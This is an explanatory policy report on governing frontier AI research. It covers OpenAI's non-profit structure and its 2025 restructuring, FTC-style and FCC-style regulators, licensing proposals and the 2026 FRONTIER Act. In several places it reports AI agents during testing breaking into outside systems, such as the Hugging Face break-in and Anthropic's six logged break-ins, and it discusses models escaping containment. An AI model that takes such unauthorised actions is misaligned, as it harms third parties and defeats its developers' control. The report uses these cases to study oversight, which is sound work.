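A company can close the accounts of researchers who rely on its models, or threaten to sue them. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", a promise by developers not to punish researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. More than 350 people signed a letter in support. Under a voluntary promise, each company would still decide what outsiders may examine. The promise would probably not cover unreleased models, and access to those is likely to require a law.

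## Why did OpenAI's non-profit turn to investors?

OpenAI is the best-known test of whether a non-profit can do frontier research. It began as a charity in 2015 and set up a company to take money from investors a little over three years later. The charity still has formal control of the company, which by November 2026 was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

### The pledge and the money

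OpenAI (2015) announced that it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business committed a total of $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years (OpenAI, 2015; Future of Life Institute, 2015).

The non-profit received much less than the announced $1 billion. An anonymous web page, *The $852B Cap Table Mess* (2026), puts the amount collected by 2019 at about $130 million. The source is weak, but its figure roughly matches OpenAI's 2024 statement that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Emails that OpenAI published alongside that statement show that Musk had pushed for the $1 billion announcement and offered to cover whatever others did not give.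 The non-profit was therefore counting heavily on Musk, who left its board in February 2018.

### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which employed about 100 people. OpenAI (2019) said that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, so it would need to invest billions of dollars in computers and staff. It also wanted to offer employees something like the shares they could get at a start-up. The first investors it named were Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and Hoffman's charitable foundation. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, much of it as computing on Microsoft's cloud.

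The company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they had fallen to single-digit multiples, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

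The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their returns. Investors therefore had very little formal power, but employees now had a financial reason to want the company to grow, and the research depended on Microsoft's computers.

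### The board dismisses Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave few details, even to staff. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it.

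Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The Decoder reports that leading researchers, including Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike, left OpenAI in the following months.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but employees and Microsoft could defeat that right without going to court. Employees could quit, and Microsoft could give them the computers to continue their work. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

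But the directors explained poorly why they fired Altman, which makes the episode harder to interpret. Employees may have trusted Altman, or may just have seen no good reason to lose him. A board that ordered a halt to one dangerous test, and published its reasons, would be asking employees to accept much less. The crisis is good evidence that a non-profit board will struggle to remove a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence that it could not stop a particular piece of research.

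### The 2025 restructuring

In September 2024 news broke that Altman planned to end the non-profit board's control of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Investors were also pressing for this. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that investors in the last two funding rounds could demand $26.6 billion back if OpenAI did not end the non-profit's control by certain deadlines.

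The attorneys general of Delaware and California impeded OpenAI's plan to end the non-profit's control. State attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. It still dropped the profit caps, arguing that they had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many companies competing.

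OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. If it had missed a year-end deadline, it could have lost $20 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Sherwood News. The company became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation then held 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. Microsoft gave up its right to be OpenAI's only cloud supplier, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune (2025) reports.

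The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. *Built to benefit everyone*, by OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), presents the stake as a way to give the non-profit major resources before AGI arrives. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by Mowshowitz, argues that the non-profit previously held most of the rights to the company's future profits and gave up far too much.

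Both could be right, depending on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose investors and staff were entitled to the first $600 billion of profits under the caps, and the non-profit to everything after that. This figure is invented, and the real arrangement was more complicated.

| Total profits (invented numbers) | Non-profit's share under the caps | Non-profit's share with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
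| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The 26% stake is better for the non-profit if profits stay below about $811 billion, and worse above that. It also pays out sooner. The foundation has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which would recover some of the difference, but only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. By giving up the caps, the non-profit lost most in the situation they were meant for, in which AGI makes its owners extremely rich.

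### What the foundation can still do

The foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the company also needs the foundation's consent to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that can elect directors.

On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk limits would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a company director.

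These are substantial powers, but the people who hold them have mixed loyalties. At first, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, and the states required only one of the seven to leave it within a year. Nearly all of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so a decision to slow the company could cost the foundation billions. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The dismissal of Altman looks like an attempt to do so, but it failed, which rather supports Weissman's point.

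The safety committee's clearest power is also over releases. It oversees development too, and California's memorandum requires a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety. But blocking releases would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

The states have limited powers of their own. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or a new mission, and must pay for any outside experts the state hires to review the plan. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, so the state would probably have to go to court to stop a change. Still, a non-profit has a public official whose job is to defend its founding purpose, and an ordinary company does not. The attorneys general preserved the OpenAI non-profit's control when its leaders had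 planned to give it up.

### Musk's lawsuit and the current owners

Musk, who by then owned a rival developer, xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He wanted Altman removed, the 2025 restructuring undone and as much as $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Other reports put the top figure at $134 billion.

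In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) points out, the jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. We therefore can't infer from the case whether the conversion was lawful. Musk said he would appeal. An antitrust claim was still open after the verdict, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

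The foundation's percentage stake has probably fallen since the restructuring because OpenAI has sold many new shares, though its control does not depend on the size of its stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and about $11 billion more in November at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. If those sales diluted every earlier holder equally, the foundation would now own about 22%, worth roughly $275 billion. Parameter describes an unconfirmed ownership table that circulated in April and listed the foundation at 25.8%, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the March sale.

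The foundation is now the largest American charity by estimated assets. A tax filing valued its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites the New York Times. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year.

OpenAI may soon have public shareholders as well. It filed confidential draft papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026), but has since delayed the plan.

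### Cost, governance or choice?

Computing costs are the simplest explanation for OpenAI's turn to investors. The company was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That is about $123 million a day, roughly as much as the non-profit had received from donors in total by 2019. Musk seems to have accepted the argument, since SFist reports evidence from the trial that he agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed major investors.

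Donations might have kept OpenAI near the frontier for a little longer. Outside estimates put the final training run for GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, at only a few million dollars. But Altman has said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. That would have used up most of what donors had given, before OpenAI paid for staff or experiments.

The board had no investors to resist until OpenAI sought them in 2019, so weak governance cannot explain that decision, but it does help explain what happened next. The board kept its legal powers while the company came to rely on Microsoft's computers and on employees with valuable stakes, and OpenAI later accepted money on terms that penalized it for keeping the non-profit in control. A better design might have used several computing suppliers and given employees less to gain from growth, though both changes would have made it harder for OpenAI to compete.

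The costs were unavoidable only because OpenAI chose to build the most capable models. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it had "decided to scale much faster" than it first planned. It could have studied other developers' models instead, or stayed small, as the Allen Institute for AI has. The founders would reply that a small laboratory has little influence over how AGI turns out. OpenAI's lawyers argued at Musk's trial that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit structure, provided that he kept control.

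The most convincing account combines all three. The founders chose to compete at the frontier, which cost more than donors would pay, and the governance rules were too weak to restrain the investors and employees who came with the money.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has had investors from the start. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a separate check on them. The trust holds special shares that let it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so the trust, unlike OpenAI's foundation, does not gain financially when the company's value rises.

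Anthropic's trust seems better at limiting investors than founders. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes attached to Anthropic's shares, enough to decide ordinary shareholder votes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Under the trust's original terms, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' agreement. If that rule still applies, outside investors could not use it unless the founders joined them. The trust has not been tested by a public fight like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

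### How far one case can go

OpenAI's history shows that non-profit status does not by itself keep investors out, and that a board can have full legal control of a lab and still lose a dispute with its staff. It does not show that every non-profit would have the same problems. OpenAI depended on a few wealthy donors, lost the largest one early, and never had the steady public money that has kept CERN running for decades.

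OpenAI's non-profit status may not have been the main cause of its troubles. DeepMind, a London company that was never a charity, also lost autonomy to the company that paid for its computers. It sold itself to Google in 2014 and then spent years negotiating for more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. A fairer test of the non-profit model would be a laboratory with guaranteed funding for computing and no shares for its staff to lose, but nobody has yet funded one at the frontier of AI research.

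## What could a regulator modelled on the FTC or FCC do?

People who want Congress to create a strong AI regulator often name the FTC and the FCC as models, but the two work differently. The FTC mostly lets companies act, then investigates or sues those that mislead people or treat them unfairly. The FCC decides in advance who may use the airwaves and can attach conditions to its permission.

### How the FTC polices companies

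The FTC enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits (FTC, 2025). The ban on unfair practices could cover some AI accidents. For example, Hugging Face's customers could not have avoided the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but the FTC would still have to show that the injury to consumers was substantial.

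The FTC can demand documents, testimony and written answers from a company under investigation. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI investments and partnerships.

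In 2026 the FTC demanded records from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on October 15. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency reportedly plans to question top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC can therefore obtain detailed records from a developer, but in this case news of the demands came three months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

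If the FTC finds a violation, it can bring a case before its own administrative judge. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court. The FTC can act faster by asking a court for an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

An FTC order can change how a company develops AI. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. But orders have to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have reasonable data security, because the order did not say what the company had to do. An order to "test models safely" could fail for the same reason, while an order to disconnect test machines from the internet would probably be specific enough.

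The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It can ask a court for penalties if the company breaks an existing order or a specific FTC rule, or knowingly does something that the FTC has already ruled unlawful in another company's case. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order from 2012.

Specific rules would help, but the FTC's process for making them is unusually slow. Most agencies publish a proposed rule, collect comments and issue a final version. For consumer protection rules under its general authority, the FTC must also have reason to believe the practice is "prevalent", and it must offer hearings with limited cross-examination. A rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, which hardly anyone opposed, took from December 2021 to early 2024. The FTC began work in 2019 on a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel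 and finished it in 2024, but a court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped an economic analysis.

The "prevalent" requirement is a particular problem for frontier research because only one developer may be doing a dangerous experiment. Congress could avoid the requirement by passing an AI law that lets the FTC use the ordinary rulemaking procedure, as several other laws do.

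The FTC also has little authority over charities. The FTC Act covers corporations that work for their own profit or that of their members. It therefore covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's companies, but moving the same research to a true non-profit might put it outside the FTC's authority.

### How the FCC grants permission

Congress created the FCC in 1934 and put it in charge of the airwaves, except those the federal government uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission’s Spectrum Auction Authority*. If two nearby stations use the same frequency, listeners can hear neither properly, so licensing one station prevents others nearby from using its frequency. Under the U.S. Code, the FCC must grant an application if it finds that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity".

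The FCC keeps some control after granting a license. According to an FCC notice to broadcasters (2026), the agency can renew a license for a shorter term, add conditions, hold a hearing or tell a broadcaster to apply for renewal early. In April 2026 it ordered early renewal applications for all of ABC's station licenses.

The notice also shows how broadly officials can interpret "the public interest", since it covers a station's programming, its treatment of news and the character of its owner. An AI agency with the same standard could judge a model's political answers as well as its dangers, which would be especially worrying if the president could easily replace the commissioners. A law for dangerous research would be better with a narrower test, such as whether the developer can keep a model contained and its weights secure.

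The FCC's reason for licensing, scarce spectrum, does not apply to AI either. One company's training run does not interfere with another's, so AI licenses would have to be justified by danger, like the approvals that new aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors need.

The FCC also licenses radio experiments, which are closer to AI research than its better-known work is. Universities, laboratories and manufacturers can get one license for many experiments instead of applying separately for each. They must give public notice at least ten days before an experiment and name a contact, known as a "stop buzzer", who can end the transmissions immediately. The FCC can cancel the permission without a hearing. A similar license for AI would let routine tests start quickly and ensure that officials always knew whom to contact to stop one.

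FCC fines are slower. After news reports in 2018 revealed abuses of mobile phone customers' location data, the FCC took until 2024 to fine four phone companies a total of about $196 million. Some of the companies argued that the agency had denied them a jury trial. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the system because a company does not have to pay until the Justice Department wins a jury trial, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. Two years earlier, the court had stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from using its own proceedings to impose binding penalties for fraud.

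A new AI regulator therefore could not count on collecting fines quickly, though Congress could let it sue without waiting for the Justice Department. A license requirement avoids much of this delay because the company has to persuade the agency before it starts, rather than the agency having to prove its case to a jury afterwards.

### One training run under each model

Suppose a developer plans a large model in January and trains it from March to June. In July its staff start using the model and testing how well it can attack computer systems, and in October the company puts it on sale. The middle column of the table shows what the FTC could do under its present powers. The last column shows what a regulator modelled on the FCC could do if a new law required one license to train and test a model and another to release it. The FCC has no such power over AI now.

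| Stage | FTC model | FCC model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning (January) | The developer need not tell the agency, which can find out by asking | The developer applies and describes its safeguards |
| Training (March to June) | The agency can seek an injunction if it has reason to believe the developer is about to break the law | Inspectors can check the safeguards and suspend the license |
| Internal use and tests (July) | The agency can investigate if it hears of an accident | The license limits what the model may connect to, and the developer must report accidents |
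| Release (October) | The agency can sue over false safety claims or likely injury | The developer needs a second license |
| Agency could first learn of the run | January if it asks, but perhaps not until an accident or the release | January, from the application |
| Agency could first stop the run | Training, if a court agrees, but more likely after an accident | January, by refusing the license |

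The FTC could learn of the run in January only if it happened to ask the developer about its training runs. To stop the training, it would need to show that the run was likely to injure consumers unfairly, or that the developer was deceiving them, perhaps by dropping a safety measure it had publicly promised. A court might be reluctant to call an ordinary training run unfair before anything had gone wrong.

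The license gives the agency a much earlier chance to prevent accidents, but it would not necessarily have prevented the ones in 2026. Anthropic would probably have stated in its application, in good faith, that its test machines were offline, so an inspector would have had to check them.

The FTC already uses a method between these two models for large mergers. The companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the merger. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. To block a merger, the agency generally goes to court. Under a similar rule, the agency in the example would learn about the training run in January and have until March to object.

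Belfield suggests requiring advance notice of frontier training runs at first, and later a risk assessment for each. If the dangers grew, runs could eventually need regulators' approval, as rocket launches do. Advance notice would create much less paperwork than licensing, but the agency would still need a legal reason to object to a run. Merger law bans deals that may substantially reduce competition, which gives regulators a reason to object to them. An AI law would need its own grounds for objection, such as a serious risk that a model could escape during tests.

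### Proposals before 2025

Early proposals for an AI agency mostly concerned products or better advice for the government. In 2014, the law professor Ryan Calo suggested a Federal Robotics Commission to advise governments and courts on robots and AI (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026, *Annotated Bibliography*). The commission would have brought experts together but had little power to stop anyone.

Andrew Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer, proposed a much stronger agency in "An FDA for Algorithms". The title refers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. The agency Tutt proposed would classify algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. It could require disclosures, restrict how people used an algorithm, and keep it off the market until trials showed it was safe and effective. In the example, this would catch the model in October, but probably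 not in July.

In 2016 Matthew Scherer proposed using liability to encourage companies to seek approval. An agency would certify AI systems as safe. Developers would have to pay for harm caused by a certified system only if they had been negligent, but would have to pay for harm caused by an uncertified one even if they had been careful. Companies could still sell uncertified systems. The scheme would give developers good reason to avoid accidents if they could pay the damages, but would do little about accidents with damages too large for them to pay.

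In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that an agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke licenses. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a similar plan in September 2023. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models and require them to manage risks, test models before release and report accidents. The plan came closer to covering research than the other congressional proposals from this period, but it was a two-page outline that left most details open.

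Two bills from that time were mainly about large online platforms. The Digital Platform Commission Act, from Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch, would have created a commission to make rules for "systemically important" platforms, including rules on risk assessments and outside audits of their algorithms. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the commission would have chosen these platforms based on factors such as market power and number of daily users. A model still in testing has no public users, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

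Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a commission that would license the largest platforms and could revoke a license for repeated, serious lawbreaking. The threat of losing a license might also have made a big company more careful in its research, but a specialist AI developer might not have needed one. Both bills lapsed in January 2025.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, proposes a new agency in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. It would identify a risk, bring in industry experts to help write a code of conduct, decide whether the code was good enough, and penalize companies that broke it. Wheeler does not want to copy the FCC, and he argues that close, utility-style control would slow innovation. His approach could produce technical rules faster than the FTC does, but it would also give companies a large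 part in writing their own rules. Wheeler thinks trying to slow AI is futile, so he probably would not use the agency to halt research.

### The case for licensing research

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest early case for licensing frontier models. It recommends starting with safety standards, more information for regulators and penalties for developers that break the rules. The next step would be to require a government license to release the riskiest models, but only if the other measures seemed inadequate. According to the paper, licensing the models available at the time might be excessive.

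They also consider a license to develop a model, for three reasons. Someone could steal the model before its release. Companies often use a model internally and let outside testers try it before release, so there is no clear line between development and use. And a company may never intend to release the model. The last two reasons look stronger since the Hugging Face break-in, which an unreleased research model mostly carried out.

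A development license could require good security, a record of accidents and a risk assessment before each training run. Anderljung and colleagues point out that some other research already needs permission. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and the registration rules for dangerous pathogens include inspections.

Mark and Scher (2025) say in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would probably need to pass a new law before any agency could require such licenses. The Supreme Court expects an agency to have clear authority from Congress before making decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive a free-speech challenge because the First Amendment likely protects algorithms but not model weights. The law is unsettled, though. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a license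 before publishing his encryption software. A trial court agreed that the software was speech, but the case did not set a binding precedent.

Making AI research papers secret by law would be much harder. Courts presume that bans on publication are unconstitutional, and Mark and Scher say the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A licensing agency could therefore have more power over a company's training run than over a professor's article explaining how to do one.

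### Objections and replies

Licensing could protect the companies that already lead, since they can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a start-up can and may help write the rules. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in a later article also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, accept that the market may become more concentrated. They reply that licensing would affect only a handful of rich developers, and that the government could subsidize smaller ones and enforce antitrust law. But subsidies large enough to work at the frontier would far exceed the budget of the National AI Research Resource, which they suggest as a source of help. Keeping the license conditions few and specific would be more useful. Unlike the FCC, an AI agency would also have no physical reason to limit the number of licenses.

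Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is then to keep the full model from the public and offer a restricted service like ChatGPT. But the people inside the company still have the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they could dominate everyone else, and anyone who wanted that power would try to steal the model, take over the company or gain influence over the licensing board.

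Howard would regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development, and let many people study and improve open models. He also wants disclosure, and sometimes safety checks, before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He argues that developing a model cannot cause harm because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The 2026 accidents are a problem for this argument because they happened during development. He could answer that testing an agent on a connected computer counts as use, but then his rules would have to cover developers' own experiments, which is much of what a development license is for.

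Howard's concern about power is harder to answer. High costs already keep the best models under the control of a few organizations, and licensing would add a legal barrier. But publishing the most dangerous models would spread the power to cause harm as well as the power to resist it. Someone who fears a dominant company more than reckless individuals could reasonably prefer his approach.

A regulator would also have to decide which models need a license. Laws often set the threshold by the amount of computing used in training, but Anderljung and Korinek call this only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is in turn a rough guide to its risk. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models was growing by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest model meets today would, in two years, cover models trained with about one-eighteenth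 as much computing as the largest model at that time. The law would cover more companies, including smaller ones, unless someone kept raising the threshold.

It could also miss dangerous models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that most major AI laws are based on the assumption that progress comes mainly from pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. If developers make a model much more capable in later stages, the amount of pretraining is a poor measure of its danger.

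Congress could license developers instead of models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that companies may update a model almost weekly, so a rule for each version is hard to apply. Company-wide rules could cover internal models, research and security practices. They would address the July accidents better than a rule based on the size of one training run, but a small group that modifies a copied model could still fall outside them.

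Critics also doubt that a regulator could tell whether a model is safe. In 2024, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined this problem for approval regulation, in which the government requires experiments and grants a license based at least partly on the results. They concluded that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and the harm may spread well beyond the user.

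Tests can also easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic found six break-ins in its records of 141,006 runs. If break-ins occurred independently at that rate, a regulator that watched 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of seeing none. A clean result would be poor evidence of safety, especially if one failure could be catastrophic.

Anderljung and Korinek would require developers of the riskiest systems to present a "safety case", a structured argument that the danger is acceptable, and have the regulator look for weaknesses in it. This puts the burden of making the case on the people who know the model best, but it does not improve the evidence. If the regulator insisted on proof of safety, it might have to refuse every application. It could require less for a research license, because inspectors can check whether a test machine is offline even if they cannot predict what the model would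 do online.

Some people think existing agencies are enough. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, said there was "no AI exception to the laws on the books". The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that her successor, current chair Andrew Ferguson, agrees to some extent. The News International reports that he has suggested developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in tests that lead to hacks.

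Anderljung and Korinek reply that the government has some powers it could use against a dangerous model, including the FTC's, but none meant for this purpose. For example, they wrote in 2024 that if a developer were about to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards, it was unclear what the government could do, even if the Commerce Department found out.

This is a good argument for changing the law, but not necessarily for creating an agency. Congress often bans a specific practice and tells the FTC to treat violations as breaches of the agency's own rules, which allows penalties for a first offense. It could do the same by requiring developers to contain models during tests and report any escape. The FTC would then have a clear rule to enforce, though it would need engineers to judge whether developers had complied.

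## What federal oversight exists, and what would the 2026 bills add?

Congress has not passed a law to control frontier AI research. The federal government relies on companies' cooperation and on powers that Congress created for other purposes. Several bills from 2026 would let officials stop a dangerous model, in some cases before its release.

### What companies do voluntarily

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes technical standards but does not regulate AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work with CAISI voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI cannot demand access to a model or stop a company from using one. No statute establishes CAISI,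 so a commerce secretary could reorganize or close it. Text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by statute.

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on voluntary government review of models before release. In *United States*, a summary of the rules for AI developers, the lawyer Tam lists the government's framework for cybersecurity evaluations among the administration's voluntary safeguards. The president can order agencies to offer such tests but would need authority from Congress to make companies take them.

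In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump that calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A developer that misses the deadline would probably not break any law, but if it had publicly claimed to have an auditor, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

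Hashim and colleagues also describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. That is hard to reconcile with a voluntary framework unless companies feel unable to refuse. They might well, because the government had recently made one of them take its best models offline.

### Powers the government already has

In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The government reportedly used export controls, which let the Commerce Department require a license before a company supplies certain technology to foreigners. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule, and the company has few ways to challenge it in court.

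Export controls are poorly suited to governing dangerous research because they restrict who receives a technology, not how safely its developer tests it. A developer that cannot tell which of its customers are foreign may have to shut off a service for everyone. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States can also count as an export, but a developer could keep running the same model with a staff of citizens and permanent residents.

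The government can also stop buying from a company, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in February. That costs the company money but leaves it free to continue its research.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft they had released in June. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total, so a developer could not avoid the law by shifting work to later stages.

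A modern AI chip might sustain about 400 trillion operations a second during training. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, the run would cost about $140 million. The leading companies could therefore easily afford a run that reaches the threshold, but nearly all universities could not.

The bill adds duties as developers get larger. It measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

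| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold | Publish a report when releasing a model, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed auditor for continuing assessments |

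A developer must pass both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. This is an odd gap in a bill about dangerous research, and it would favor a well-funded non-profit, or a start-up that sells nothing until it has built something very powerful.

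A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A developer would have to explain in its framework how it identifies catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, and decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. Large developers would also send the under secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

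Developers would have to report a loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents on July 20, so it would have had to report by July 23. The rule would not have exposed Anthropic's accidents any sooner, because the company had not noticed them.

The largest developers would each hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor that the under secretary licenses. The IVO would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risks. In the invented example of the $5 trillion accident, the project would pass with the precaution and fail without it. Auditors would rightly weigh society's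 gains and losses instead of the developer's, but they would have to estimate probabilities that nobody has measured.

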